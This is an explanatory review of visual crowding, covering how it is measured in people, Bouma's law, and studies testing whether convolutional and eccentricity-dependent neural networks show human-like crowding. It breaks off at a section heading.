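# Visual crowding in deep neural networks and in human vision

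## What is visual crowding, and how is it measured?

Visual crowding occurs when a person fails to recognise an object because other objects are near it, even though they don't cover it. It is strongest in peripheral vision, which makes up most of the visual field. In 1962, the ophthalmologists James Stuart and Hermann Burian wrote of a "crowding phenomenon" to explain why people with a lazy eye scored badly on eye charts with closely spaced letters (Strasburger, 2020, *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*). Psychologists have since used crowding to study how people recognise objects. More recently, researchers have shown crowded displays to deep neural networks, programs that learn to label images from examples, to find out whether the networks fail under the same conditions as people.

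Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019), in *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, give the classic demonstration. A person keeps their eyes on a small cross. A lone letter A some way to the left is easy to name. An A of the same size, equally far to the right but in the middle of a row of letters, is not. The person may know that an A is in there somewhere and put it in the wrong place, or may see no A, or may see odd letter-like shapes built from parts of several neighbours. Slide the neighbours outward and, at a certain distance, the A comes back. The A is the *target* and its neighbours are *flankers*. The distance of the target from the point of fixation is its *eccentricity*, which vision scientists give in degrees of visual angle. (A little finger at arm's length covers about one degree.)

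Blur can't explain crowding, since it would also make the lone A hard to recognize. Rosenholtz and colleagues quote Jerome Lettvin as saying, "It is not as if these things go out of focus".

Crowding is also distinct from poor acuity. Acuity is the size of the smallest letter a person can read when it stands alone. Both get worse with eccentricity, but they develop differently in children, so a single limit on vision is unlikely to explain both. Waugh, Formankiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Crowding Distance in Children*, tested 227 children aged three to eleven and 40 adults. From age three, acuity improved by a factor of 1.4 and came close to adult levels at six. The distance at which flankers interfere shrank by a factor of 4.8 and did not come close to adult levels until eight.

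Masking is harder to distinguish from crowding. In masking, one pattern makes another hard to detect, as when a bright stripe hides a faint one. Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004), in *Crowding is unlike ordinary masking*, looked for a diagnostic test to tell the two apart. Chakravarthi, Rubruck and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the in-out asymmetry in visual crowding*, list the differences that researchers now rely on. Masking impairs detection, whereas in crowding the observer knows that something is there but can't identify it. The reach of masking grows with the size of the objects and does not depend on eccentricity, while the reach of crowding grows with eccentricity and does not depend on object size.

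### A trial, step by step

*The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory procedure in which the observer looks at a crosshair while an eye tracker follows their gaze. Once the gaze has stayed within 1.5 degrees of the crosshair for 250 milliseconds, three letters appear off to one side for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to jump to them. The observer identifies the middle letter by clicking one of nine possible answers shown in a row, hears a beep if the answer was right, and looks back at the crosshair for the next trial.

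Experimenters can use this task to measure either accuracy or a threshold. To measure accuracy, they fix the spacing between the letters, count the correct answers, and repeat at other spacings to trace a curve. The threshold is the spacing at which the observer reaches a set level of accuracy. Kurzawski's team estimated the spacing for 70% correct from 35 trials, using an adaptive procedure that chose each new spacing based on the earlier answers. This threshold, measured from the centre of the target to the centre of the flanker, is called the *critical spacing* or crowding distance. A large critical spacing means bad crowding, because even distant flankers make the target harder to identify.

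An observer who expects a letter 5 degrees to the right may look there, usually without meaning to, and then the letter is no longer in the periphery. When the same laboratory tested 100 people without an eye tracker, it measured much weaker crowding than in the 50 people whose gaze it had checked. Critical spacing averaged 0.12 of the eccentricity when it should have been about 0.20. As a cheaper alternative to an eye tracker, Kurzawski, Pombo and colleagues (2023), in *EasyEyes*, had 12 observers follow a slowly moving crosshair with the mouse cursor, which is nearly impossible without looking at it. Thresholds measured this way at home did not differ significantly from laboratory ones.

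### Bouma's law

The best-known fact about crowding is a rule of proportion:

critical spacing = *b* × eccentricity, with *b* near 0.5.

For a target 10 degrees from fixation, the critical spacing is 0.5 × 10 = 5 degrees, so a flanker 3 degrees from the target should interfere and one 6 degrees away should not. If the target is 2 degrees from fixation, the critical spacing shrinks to 1 degree, and a flanker 3 degrees away no longer interferes.

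Bouma's rule comes from a 1970 experiment in which Herman Bouma showed people a lowercase letter, alone or between two x's, for 200 milliseconds to the left or right of fixation. Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021) re-examined his data in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes*. At 5 degrees from fixation, people named about 80% of the lone letters. With a gap of about 2.4 degrees between target and flankers, accuracy was still 80%, but with a gap of 1.5 degrees it fell below 60%. Accuracy therefore began to fall when the gap was roughly half the target's eccentricity.

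The value of one half for *b* depends heavily on how "interference" is defined, as Coates and colleagues showed by fitting curves to Bouma's results. If critical spacing is the point where accuracy has dropped to 60% of its level for lone letters, *b* lies between 0.15 and 0.3. If it is the point where accuracy is still at 90% of that level, *b* rises to 0.6 or 0.7. Bouma used a strict standard, which gives a large *b*, because he wanted the distance at which flankers do essentially no harm.

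Bouma measured spacing as the empty space between letters, but most researchers now measure from centre to centre. Strasburger points out that the centre-to-centre version of Bouma's law needs an extra term for the width of a letter. Without it, the critical spacing at fixation would be zero, which would put the flankers on top of the target. He considers the linear growth of critical spacing with eccentricity to be the essential part of the law, and lets the slope vary from task to task.

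The survey by Kurzawski and colleagues is the largest laboratory test of that straight line. They measured 13 crowding distances in each of 50 people, twice over, at fixation and at 5 and 10 degrees to the right, to the left, above and below. They fitted

critical spacing = *b* × (eccentricity + φ₀),

where φ₀ is a small constant that keeps the spacing above zero at the centre of gaze. The best fit had *b* = 0.23 and φ₀ = 0.24 degrees. For the target at 10 degrees, this gives 0.23 × 10.24, or about 2.4 degrees, half of what the textbook rule gives.

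Most of that gap comes from differences in method. The survey used a more lenient threshold than Bouma's, offered nine possible answers instead of his 25, and placed the flankers by a different rule. It also included some flanker positions where crowding is weak. After the researchers corrected for the threshold, the number of answers and the flanker placement, the value for letters to the right of fixation was 0.24, roughly comparable to 0.35 for Bouma's own data and an average of 0.30 across five modern studies.

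With only two constants, the line accounted for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of crowding distance. Some of this fit comes from the wide range of the data, which ran from under a tenth of a degree at fixation to several degrees in the periphery. A rising line would account for much of that variation even if its details were wrong. Adding factors for the direction from fixation, the arrangement of the flankers, the font and the individual raised the figure to 94%. These factors have sizable effects. The slope was 0.18 to the right of fixation and 0.38 above it, and it varied about twofold from person to person.

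The line relating critical spacing to eccentricity also curves. Its estimated slope rose by a factor of 1.4 between 5 and 10 degrees, so the team tested ten of the observers out to 30 degrees. In those data, a curve with a squared term explained 95% of the variation, and a straight line explained 90%. For comparing a network with human vision, the well-supported part of Bouma's law is that critical spacing grows steadily with eccentricity, while the value 0.5 is a convention with a range around it.

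### At the centre of gaze

Crowding happens even where a person is looking directly, although researchers disagreed about this for decades. The effect there is so small that blur, masking and tiny eye movements can all be mistaken for it. Kurzawski and colleagues found an average crowding distance of 0.08 degrees at fixation. They used a specially narrow font because ordinary letters that close together would be too small to read.

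Clark, Prahalad and Poletti (2026), in *Distinct eccentricity-driven dynamics in foveal and extrafoveal visual crowding*, measured crowding in the foveola, the central degree of vision, where sight is sharpest. Using a high-precision eye tracker, they tested six people on narrow digits at the point of fixation and at 10, 15 and 25 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) from it. Critical spacing rose from 2.9 arcminutes at the centre to 4.0 at the farthest position, while the smallest readable digit *without* flankers stayed about the same. This growth was slower than it was farther out, with a slope of 0.042 in the foveola against 0.149 between 1 and 6 degrees. The sample was small, only four people took part in the outer measurements, and the place where slow growth gives way to fast growth differed between individuals. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the slope is shallower near the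 centre, but not to say exactly where the shallow part ends.

### What human crowding looks like in detail

If a network loses accuracy when flankers are added, clutter impairs it, but the impairment could have many causes. To say that the network crowds as people do, one would want it to reproduce six features of the human effect. The most obvious is that accuracy recovers as the flankers move away from the target, over a distance that grows with eccentricity.

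Object size has little effect on the extent of crowding. In *The extent of crowding in peripheral vision*, Tripathy and Cavanagh (2002) asked people to report the orientation of a letter T among four distractors. Letter size varied fivefold, but the zone of interference did not scale with it. Coates and colleagues agree, but warn that letters that are barely legible, or so large that people never get them wrong, give no usable critical spacing, so a poor choice of sizes can create a false size effect.

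Flankers impair recognition more when they resemble the target. Coates and colleagues had four people judge the orientation of a letter U shown 9 degrees to the right of fixation. In a brief display, critical spacing was 1.55 times as large when the flankers were randomly oriented U's as when they were assorted other letters. In a longer display, it was 1.34 times as large. Some of this difference may come from people confusing a flanker with the target, since a flanking U, unlike a K, shows a possible answer.

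Crowding also depends on where the flankers lie. Radial flankers lie on the line from fixation through the target, and tangential flankers lie at right angles to that line. For a target directly to the right of fixation, radial flankers are to its left and right, and tangential flankers are above and below it. Radial flankers interfere more. Kurzawski and colleagues found that the tangential crowding distance was only 0.55 times the radial one, so the zone of interference is an oval elongated toward fixation. *Return to isotropy*, a conference abstract on four participants tested at up to 30 degrees, reports that this difference shrinks in the far periphery, so the zone may become rounder there.

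Of two radial flankers, the outer one, farther from fixation, interferes more than the inner one, even though the inner one is easier to see. Chakravarthi and colleagues measured this asymmetry in 38 people, using a target letter 7.5 degrees from fixation and a single flanker on either the inner or outer side. To name the target correctly half the time, people needed letters 1.5 to 4.5 times as large with the outer flanker as with the inner one, depending on where the target was and whether they knew where to expect it. (Spacing grew with letter size, so larger letters also mean a larger crowding distance.) The asymmetry can help distinguish crowding from surround suppression, in which a surrounding pattern weakens the response to a central one. Surround suppression also extends farther at greater eccentricity and doesn't depend on object size, but earlier work had found no such asymmetry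 in it.

When people misidentify the target, they often report a flanker instead, more often than random guessing would produce. In *Cholinergic enhancement reduces orientation-specific surround suppression but not visual crowding*, a drug study with a letter task, flanker letters made up 56.2% of the wrong answers. The paper gives the chance rate as 11.1%, and doubling that to allow for two different flankers still leaves a wide gap.

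Which flanker people report is less settled. In *Mixture model investigation of the inner–outer asymmetry in visual crowding*, Shechter and Yashar (2021) asked observers to report the tilt of striped patches, and observers reported the outer patch much more often than the inner one. With letters and digits, the bias can favor the inner flanker. Clark and colleagues found more reports of the inner digit both within the foveola and outside it. The outer flanker can evidently reduce accuracy more even when observers report the inner one more often. A test based on accuracy and a test based on errors could therefore give opposite results for the same network.

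In some arrangements, adding more flankers *improves* recognition of a crowded target, an effect researchers call uncrowding. Researchers still disagree about why crowding happens, but the leading theories hold that the visual system combines signals over regions that widen with eccentricity.

### Convolutional networks, decoders and unfamiliar images

Most of the networks that researchers have compared with people are convolutional networks, or CNNs. To a CNN an image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture. The network's basic part is a *filter*, a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

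output at (*i*, *j*) = max(0, *c* + Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × image(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*)).

The filter then moves over by one pixel and computes the sum again. If its weights are negative on the left and positive on the right, the output is high at vertical edges with dark on the left and light on the right. A layer has many such filters, and each produces a grid that maps where its pattern occurs in the image. The next layer's filters work on those maps and can respond to combinations of patterns, such as corners, curves and bits of texture. Filters in later layers can respond to something like a wheel or an eye.

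The network applies *pooling* between some of its layers, combining neighbouring outputs into one, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This makes the map smaller and discards the exact position of a feature inside the block. Losing that detail helps recognition, because a cat moved by one pixel should still be recognised as a cat. It also means that pooling can combine features of two nearby objects into a single number.

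A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields widen with depth. In the first layer of three-by-three filters, each unit's receptive field is 3 pixels wide. The width grows to 4 after a two-by-two pooling step that halves the map's width and height, to 8 after a second layer of filters, to 10 after another pooling step, and to 18 after a third layer of filters. In a deep network, the receptive fields of the last units can cover the whole image, including the target and flankers.

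The last stage of the network is a *classifier*. For each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the preceding layer's outputs, then converts these sums into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them on a large set of labelled images so that the correct label gets a higher probability. An ordinary CNN is called a *feedforward* network because signals travel only from pixels to label.

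Researchers often want to test a network on something it has no label for. For example, a common stimulus in this field is the vernier, which is two vertical bars, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. A network trained to recognise objects has no output for the direction of that offset. Researchers therefore leave the network unchanged, record the activity of one layer for many verniers, and train a small separate classifier, a *decoder*, to read the direction from that activity. Neuroscientists use decoders on brain activity in the same way. *Spatial contextual effects in primary visual cortex limit feature representation under crowding* used them to read a target's orientation from the joint activity of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. The decoders were least precise when distractors were close to the target. For neurons with receptive fields 3 to 5 degrees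 from the centre of gaze, distractors more than about 2.3 degrees from the target made no significant difference, which is roughly in line with Bouma's rule.

A decoder's success shows that the network contains the information in a form that a simple decoder can extract, but not that the network uses it. Failure is even weaker evidence, because a different decoder, or the same one with more training, might have succeeded.

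An *off-distribution* image differs systematically from the images a network was trained on. If a network learned handwritten digits from pictures of single, centered digits, a picture of three digits side by side is off-distribution, even though each digit is of a familiar kind. If accuracy drops on such pictures, crowding in the human sense is one possible cause, and the unfamiliar arrangement is another. This ambiguity rarely arises when people are tested with letters, since anyone who reads has spent years looking at letters in rows.

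The last difference is that human vision is uneven by construction. As Clark and colleagues describe, each light receptor at the very centre of the retina has its own connection to the brain, whereas farther out many receptors share one, and the visual cortex devotes a disproportionately large area to the centre. In an ordinary CNN, the pixels are equally dense everywhere, the same filters apply at every position, and the receptive fields within a layer are all the same size. If a target and its flankers move together from the middle of the image towards the edge, the filters give much the same outputs in a different place.

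In a convolutional neural network (CNN), "eccentricity" is the distance in pixels from the centre of the image, and the filters do not treat the centre differently from any other position. If crowding in a CNN does increase with eccentricity, the increase must come from the image borders, where part of a filter falls outside the image; from training photographs that mostly show their subject in the middle; from a classifier that has learned to weight some positions more than others; or from sampling that a researcher has deliberately made coarser towards the edge.

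## Do networks trained on single objects fail when other objects are added?

Small convolutional networks trained on single objects do fail when other objects are added. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, ran the first study devoted to the question. They wanted to find out when clutter makes an object recogniser fail and which designs resist it, not to model human crowding. They measured only accuracy, so "crowding" in their results means a loss of accuracy when flankers are present. This is a much looser test than the six features of human crowding.

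### Even digits among odd ones

The networks learned to name the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 from examples in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the main experiments, each training digit stood alone on a black background, somewhere along a horizontal line. At test, the researchers added three kinds of flankers: odd digits from MNIST, letters in many typefaces from notMNIST, and handwritten characters from Omniglot. The networks had no labels for these flankers, so the task was to name the even digit. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

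Each image was 1,920 pixels square, and the target digit was 120 pixels wide. The researchers then shrank the image to 60 by 60 pixels, which left the target less than four pixels wide. The filters were five pixels wide, so when a flanker was 120 pixels from the target in the original image, a single filter in the first layer could cover parts of both.

The researchers used four layouts, all in the right half of the image. With a 4 as the target and a 7 as the flanker, the layouts from the centre outward were 4 (the target alone), 74 (an inner flanker), 47 (an outer flanker) and 747 (the same flanker on both sides). In one series of tests, they kept the spacing at 120 pixels and moved the whole group outward. In another, they kept the target in place and moved the flankers away from it.

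Some theories attribute human crowding to pooling, so Volokitin's team built three versions of an ordinary CNN that pooled at different rates. Each had three rounds of filters and max pooling, followed by a classifier. The "no total pooling" version shrank the feature maps only a little, from 60 pixels wide to 54, 48 and 42, so the classifier still received the rough position of every feature. "Progressive" pooling cut the width to 27, then 11, then 1. "At end" pooling cut it to 54, then 48, then 1. A map one pixel wide holds only the strongest response to its feature anywhere in the image. The classifier then receives the strongest response to a loop and the strongest response to a vertical stroke, but no information about whether the two belonged to the same character.

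### Which flankers do the most harm

The CNNs were less accurate when flankers were present. Two flankers reduced accuracy at least as much as one, and the reduction was smaller when the flankers were farther from the target. Accuracy stayed the same when the target and flankers moved outward together, as expected of a network that applies the same filters everywhere. However, inner and outer flankers had different effects, which Volokitin and colleagues attributed to the image border.

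The researchers say in their abstract that pooling in early layers increases crowding. Their results for the plain CNNs don't support this. Pooling over positions seems to have helped these networks, since the version without total pooling was the worst of the three at naming lone digits. The evidence against early pooling comes from a different network design, which pools across image scales.

The kind of flanker mattered too. Among handwritten flankers, those that looked more like the targets did more harm, with odd digits doing slightly more than Omniglot characters, which look similar to digits but aren't digits. The researchers attribute this to the Omniglot characters activating the network's learned filters less.

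Typeset letters don't fit this pattern, because they look less like handwritten digits than the Omniglot characters do, yet they did much more harm than either the Omniglot characters or the odd digits. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the number of white pixels, which form the strokes. About 40% of the pixels in the typeset letters are white, compared with about 20% for the digits and the Omniglot characters. The filters respond to strokes and edges, so a bold letter activates more of them. Max pooling then passes on the strongest responses, regardless of which object produced them.

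Size is unlikely to be the reason. Volokitin and colleagues explain in the notes to their published code that they drew the letters and Omniglot characters at 85 pixels, which is about the size of an MNIST digit's strokes without the blank margin that brings it to 120 pixels. The ink explanation is plausible, but it rests on one comparison between collections that also differ in other ways, and the study did not test letters thinned or dimmed to match the digits.

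### A network with a sharp centre

The other design was an *eccentricity-dependent network*, which samples the image finely at the centre and coarsely towards the edge. Poggio, Mutch and Isik (2014), in *Computational role of eccentricity dependent cortical magnification*, had proposed it as a model of the visual cortex. They argued that recognising an object at any distance matters more than recognising it at any position, because an eye movement corrects for position but correcting for distance means moving the whole body. When a person walks towards an object they are looking at, its details move outward as they grow. The visual system therefore needs large receptive fields over a wide area but small ones only near the centre. From measurements in monkeys and people, Poggio and colleagues estimated that the cortex has about 40 by 40 units at each size. The finest set would span less than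 half a degree and the coarsest about 6 degrees.

Volokitin and colleagues built their version by cutting 11 square crops out of each image, all centred on its middle. The smallest was 60 pixels wide, and each was √2 times as wide as the one before, up to the full 1,920 pixels. They resized every crop to 60 by 60 pixels, which makes the large crops coarse, and ran the same filters over all of them. At some layer, the network then pooled across scales by keeping the strongest response among the crops at each position.

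Although the network had trained only on lone digits, it recognised flanked targets at the centre in the tests. It failed on them farther out. The sizes of the crops explain much of this result. When a 120-pixel target is at the exact centre with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side, the 120-pixel crop contains the whole target and no part of the flankers, so it shows a lone digit, as in training. When the group is moved so that the target is 240 pixels from the centre, the narrowest crop that holds the whole target is 679 pixels wide, and it also includes the inner flanker and part of the outer one.

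Accuracy among flankers was lower when the researchers pooled all the scales together after the first layer than when they waited until the last, which is the basis for the abstract's remark about early pooling. By contrast, in an earlier study from the same group, *Eccentricity Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Roig and colleagues, 2017), the version that pooled across scales early coped best with clutter. That study used seven crops, with at most two covering any given eccentricity. The early-pooling version's accuracy climbed steeply as the spacing approached half the target's eccentricity, as Bouma's law would predict, but levelled off near 70%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had no way to tell the network to report the middle digit. Whether early pooling across scales helps or hurts evidently depends on the rest of the design.

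The advantage at the centre also depended on brightness. A central digit fills much of a small crop and very little of a large one, so the small crops have more white pixels and tend to win when the network keeps the strongest response. To even this out, Volokitin and colleagues tried "contrast normalisation", in which they divided the pixel values of crop number *i* by

(√2)^(11 − *i*).

This dims the smallest crop 32-fold and leaves the full image unchanged. Accuracy was then the same at every eccentricity, and recognition at the centre was no longer especially resistant to clutter.

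The hardest test used digits pasted into photographs of places. The plain CNN and the eccentricity-dependent network with contrast normalisation both failed. Without normalisation, the eccentricity-dependent network recognised the digits, but only near the middle of the image. Crop size may again explain the effect of position. A close crop around a central digit shows hardly any of the scene, but a digit 240 pixels from the centre covers only about 3% of the narrowest crop that contains it.

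Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, object that these models may simply have been biased towards the most central object. Volokitin's own results support this objection. Without normalisation, one flanker on the inner side impaired recognition as much as a flanker on each side. The 2017 paper attributes this to the network classifying whatever lies at the centre and failing when that object is unfamiliar. If so, the features of target and flanker need not have mixed.

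The objection doesn't apply to the plain CNNs, which had no high-resolution centre and still lost accuracy. Their quality is a more serious worry. Lonnqvist and colleagues call them small-scale and doubt that they could reliably show behaviour as complex as crowding. NIPS 2017 accepted *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* and published its reviews. One reviewer similarly calls the architecture "very primitive" and the digit accuracy far lower than a practical system should reach, and points out that networks for reading street numbers already handled much more clutter.

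Volokitin and colleagues suggest that the central bias could let the network train on lone objects and still work in clutter, if another mechanism chose where to look. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) later took up this combination in *Eccentricity Dependent Neural Network with Recurrent Attention*. The reviewer notes that some object detectors already do something similar by proposing regions that might contain an object and classifying each one separately. Part of the difficulty remains, since a system must find the target among the clutter before it can centre on it.

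### Training with flankers

One possible remedy is to put flankers in the training images. Volokitin's team tried this with two networks: a CNN with pooling at the end, and an eccentricity-dependent network with contrast normalisation. In each training image, the same odd digit appeared on both sides of the target, 120 pixels away. When the test images also had flankers at 120 pixels, both networks named flanked targets more accurately than lone ones. With the flankers at 240 pixels, accuracy fell below the level for lone targets.

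The networks did worse with the flankers 240 pixels away than with the flankers closer, whereas in human crowding, moving the flankers away helps. The drop therefore can't be due to the flankers being too close. A likelier cause is that the layout no longer matched the training images. Even a lone digit is off-distribution for a network trained only on triplets.

Including flankers in the training set improved performance at the trained spacing, so the abstract of the June 2017 preprint goes too far in stating that it "does not improve performance with crowding". The researchers also concluded that a network would need training on every possible arrangement of target and flankers to be robust to all clutter. Another NIPS reviewer objected that two spacings could not justify this conclusion.

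In the version published in the conference proceedings, Volokitin and colleagues added an experiment with more varied training. They drew the spacing on each side of the target independently from 120, 240 and 480 pixels, then tested the networks at 360 pixels, a spacing absent from the training images. Accuracy did not fall in any of the networks. Next they put two flankers on each side instead of one. The CNN did much worse, and the eccentricity-dependent network with contrast normalisation also failed to generalise. Only the version without normalisation generalised, and only when the target was at the centre.

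They also reworded the abstract, and now deny only that such training makes networks robust to "configurations not seen at training". This is still slightly too broad, because training did prepare the networks for the 360-pixel spacing, which was new. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that training at three spacings prepared the networks for a fourth between two of them, but did not prepare the CNN for more flankers.

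### Recognisers trained on more varied clutter

Networks trained on far more varied images do much better. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) used images that each held one complete digit among fragments of other digits, all placed at random. A CNN with two convolutional layers misclassified 7.83% of 60-pixel images with four fragments and 16.51% of 100-pixel images with eight. A network that processed the smaller images in four successive glimpses misclassified 7.1%. Because of the random placement, the test images contained arrangements that were not in the training images, so a CNN evidently does not need to train on every arrangement if the training images sample them widely enough.

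Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, laid fragments of digits over a target digit and trained each network on 100,000 such images. A feedforward network with filters three pixels wide had an error rate of 6.24% with 10 fragments and 75.63% with 50. Widening the filters to five pixels reduced these rates to 1.73% and 29.58%. A recurrent network, with connections within layers and from the higher layer back to the lower one, had rates of 0.80% and 9.32%. The fragments partly cover the target, so these tests do not separate crowding from occlusion.

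Spoerer and colleagues took the networks trained on 50 fragments and tested them on clean digits. The feedforward network with five-pixel filters made 0.34% errors, and the recurrent one 0.55%. Both did better without the clutter, whereas Volokitin's networks did worse on lone digits than on the triplets they were trained on. The likely reason is that random fragments have no fixed layout to learn, so the digit itself is the only reliable clue. The network with three-pixel filters made 79.37% errors on clean digits, but it had barely learned the original task.

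Clutter in the training images can also change how a network works. In *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021), recurrent networks trained on cluttered images learned to filter out irrelevant parts of the image. Networks of the same design, trained on the same objects without clutter, did no such filtering, which was unnecessary because everything in their images belonged to the target. The same may be true of Volokitin's networks, since training on lone digits doesn't require a network to learn to ignore anything.

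A network can also handle more objects than it saw in training. *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2023) describes a network that divides a scene into separate objects without naming them. After training on scenes with up to four objects, it scored only marginally lower on scenes with five or six. Separating objects is easier than recognising one of them, so this result does not contradict the failure of Volokitin's CNN with four flankers, but it suggests that the failure is not inevitable.

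New kinds of clutter remain a problem. *IRASNet* (2024), a study of programs that identify targets in radar images, reports that even methods designed to suppress or ignore clutter lost accuracy when the background contained grass, trees or shadows that were missing from the training images. It attributes this loss to CNNs learning correlations between targets and the clutter around them, so that new clutter shifts the features they use to decide.

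Studies of image distortions such as visual noise have found similar results. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on that distortion but gained little or nothing on others. However, networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness across 17 sets of unusual images, although none came close on images with the fine detail filtered out. These tests did not measure crowding, but they suggest that results from networks trained on five kinds of digit may not hold for networks trained on millions of photographs.

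Training also improves people's performance under crowding, but researchers disagree about how far the benefit transfers. *Perceptual learning of a crowding task* describes two earlier studies. In one, people practised naming the middle letter of three at 10 degrees from fixation, and they also improved at spacings they had not practised. In the other, people improved only if the combination of target and flankers stayed the same throughout training.

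## Does the failure follow the human pattern?

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (preprint 2019; *Neural Networks*, 2020) tested whether crowding affects CNNs as it affects people. Other researchers had proposed CNNs as a guide to human object recognition because the networks recognise objects so well. If they are a good guide, they should fail where people fail, and crowding is a good test because psychologists have measured it so thoroughly. Lonnqvist and colleagues varied the spacing, size and colour of the letters and the position of the flankers, as psychologists do. Flankers impaired the networks in a pattern that was much the same across networks but differed from the human one.

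### Three networks and eight letters

The smallest of the three networks was modelled on AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the deep learning boom. VGG-16 has twice as many layers and uses small filters throughout. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers grouped into blocks. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, so fine detail from an early layer can reach a late one directly.

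The task was to name a target letter, one of eight, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The images were 224 pixels across, and the target was 56 pixels from the centre. During training, the target always appeared without flankers. At test, the researchers placed flankers 25 to 45 pixels from the target.

They also simulated the loss of acuity that people have away from fixation. Otherwise, the networks would have received a sharper letter than a person does. This makes the comparison fairer without building crowding into the networks. The basic task did not become hard, since the networks still named nearly all the letters shown alone.

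The AlexNet-like network correctly identified 96.97% of lone letters, but its accuracy fell to 35% or lower with one flanker. DenseNet-121 was almost as accurate on lone letters, at 96.11%, but was far more robust to flankers. Accuracy on lone letters is evidently a poor predictor of accuracy in clutter.

The contrast also suggests that unfamiliar flankers alone are not enough to make a network fail. Both networks had trained only on lone letters, so flankers were equally new to both, yet DenseNet-121 did not fail. Novelty may still have contributed to the small network's failure. It isn't clear what protected the large one, because the two designs differ in both depth and wiring.

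### How far the interference reaches

For a person looking at the centre of the image, Bouma's law puts the limit of interference at

0.5 × 56 = 28 pixels.

Most of the tested spacings are beyond the human limit. A person would have little trouble with a flanker 45 pixels away, which is 0.8 times the target's eccentricity, but the small network did. The researchers extrapolated from its results and estimated that the interference would end at 218 pixels, which is 3.9 times the eccentricity and nearly eight times the human limit.

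The human limit depends on how it is defined. With the slope of 0.23 from the survey by Kurzawski and colleagues, it would be about 13 pixels, and every spacing in the experiment would be outside it. With a slope of 0.7, the strictest reading of Bouma's data, it would be 39 pixels. No definition brings it close to 218 pixels.

The estimated limit of 218 pixels falls outside the picture, since no point in a square image 224 pixels wide is more than about 214 pixels from a target that is 56 pixels from the centre. The estimate also assumes that a trend measured over 20 pixels continues for another 173. The number is better read as a sign that accuracy recovered very slowly with distance than as a measured critical spacing. If so, a second letter almost anywhere in the image would reduce accuracy somewhat.

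The experiment tested few close spacings. Crowding in people is severe when flankers are well inside Bouma's limit, but only the spacings of 25 to 28 pixels fall inside it here. The small network might have a steep, human-like drop at close range as well as its long, shallow one, and this experiment would hardly have detected it.

The experiment also could not test whether critical spacing grows with eccentricity, because the target appeared at only one eccentricity. The evidence on that question is still the flat accuracy of the plain CNNs that Volokitin and colleagues tested.

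### The human hallmarks, one by one

The table compares the main features of human crowding with what the letter experiment found in networks. It includes results from the earlier digit experiments where they add information.

| Feature | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Interference ends at roughly half the target's eccentricity | Interference in the AlexNet-like network extrapolates to 3.9 times the eccentricity; DenseNet-121 is far more robust |
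| Letter size | Little effect on the reach of crowding | No human-like invariance to size |
| Contrast polarity (black or white letters) | Flankers of the opposite polarity to the target do less harm | The human effect of similarity is missing, weak or reversed |
| Radial or tangential flankers | Radial flankers do more harm | An overall pattern unlike the human one |
| Inner or outer flanker | The outer flanker usually does more harm | An overall pattern unlike the human one; in the digit networks of Volokitin and colleagues, the two differed, probably because of the image border |
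| Target-flanker confusions | Wrong answers often name a flanker | No human-like tendency to name the flanker |

The row on size is perhaps the most informative. When letters grow and the spacing between their centres stays fixed, the gap between them shrinks and the flanker covers more pixels. A CNN's filters have a fixed width in pixels, so its design does not compensate for these changes. A network whose interference changes with size but not with eccentricity looks more like masking than crowding. The comparison is limited because these networks had no output to show whether they could still detect a letter they failed to identify.

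The polarity result is harder to interpret. On a grey background, swapping black for white reverses the sign of the sum that a first-layer filter computes. The layer replaces negative results with zero, so black strokes and white strokes mostly activate different filters. A CNN could use this difference to keep a white target apart from black flankers, so the absence of the human effect suggests that later layers merge the two kinds of stroke. Training would encourage this if black and white letters shared the same labels.

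In the digit experiments, similarity mattered slightly among handwritten flankers but could not explain the harm done by typeset letters. Similarity can be in shape, colour or amount of ink, and a network may respond to one of these but not another.

In people, too, the effect of similarity varies with distance, as indicated by the title of a study by Skoczek, Acton and colleagues (2025), *Target-flanker similarity alters the spatial profile of visual crowding*. They asked observers how a ring with a gap in it appeared when two similar rings flanked it. A proper test of a network would vary similarity and distance together and compare the whole profile with the human one.

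### Wrong answers and untrained letters

Confusions between target and flanker are more informative than accuracy because they show what replaced the right answer. If the flanker is one of the eight trained letters, there are seven possible wrong answers, so random errors would name the flanker one time in seven, or about 14%. People name the flanker more often than their chance rate, but the networks had no comparable tendency. The digit experiments could not have revealed one because their networks had no labels for the flankers.

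People may pick up a whole letter from the wrong place while networks blend the parts of two letters into a third, but the networks' failure to name the flanker doesn't establish this difference. A network that defaults to one label whenever the image is unfamiliar would also fail to name the flanker. So would a network whose classifier had learned to give most weight to features at the target's position, which is useful when every training letter is equally far from the centre.

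The flankers S and H, which weren't among the trained letters, had erratic effects on the networks. A reader sees an S as a letter like any other, but a network with eight labels was never trained to tell the curves of an S apart from anything, and those curves may happen to support one trained letter and count against another. Averages over flankers therefore depend a good deal on which letters the experimenter picked.

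### Does a network need to show all of them?

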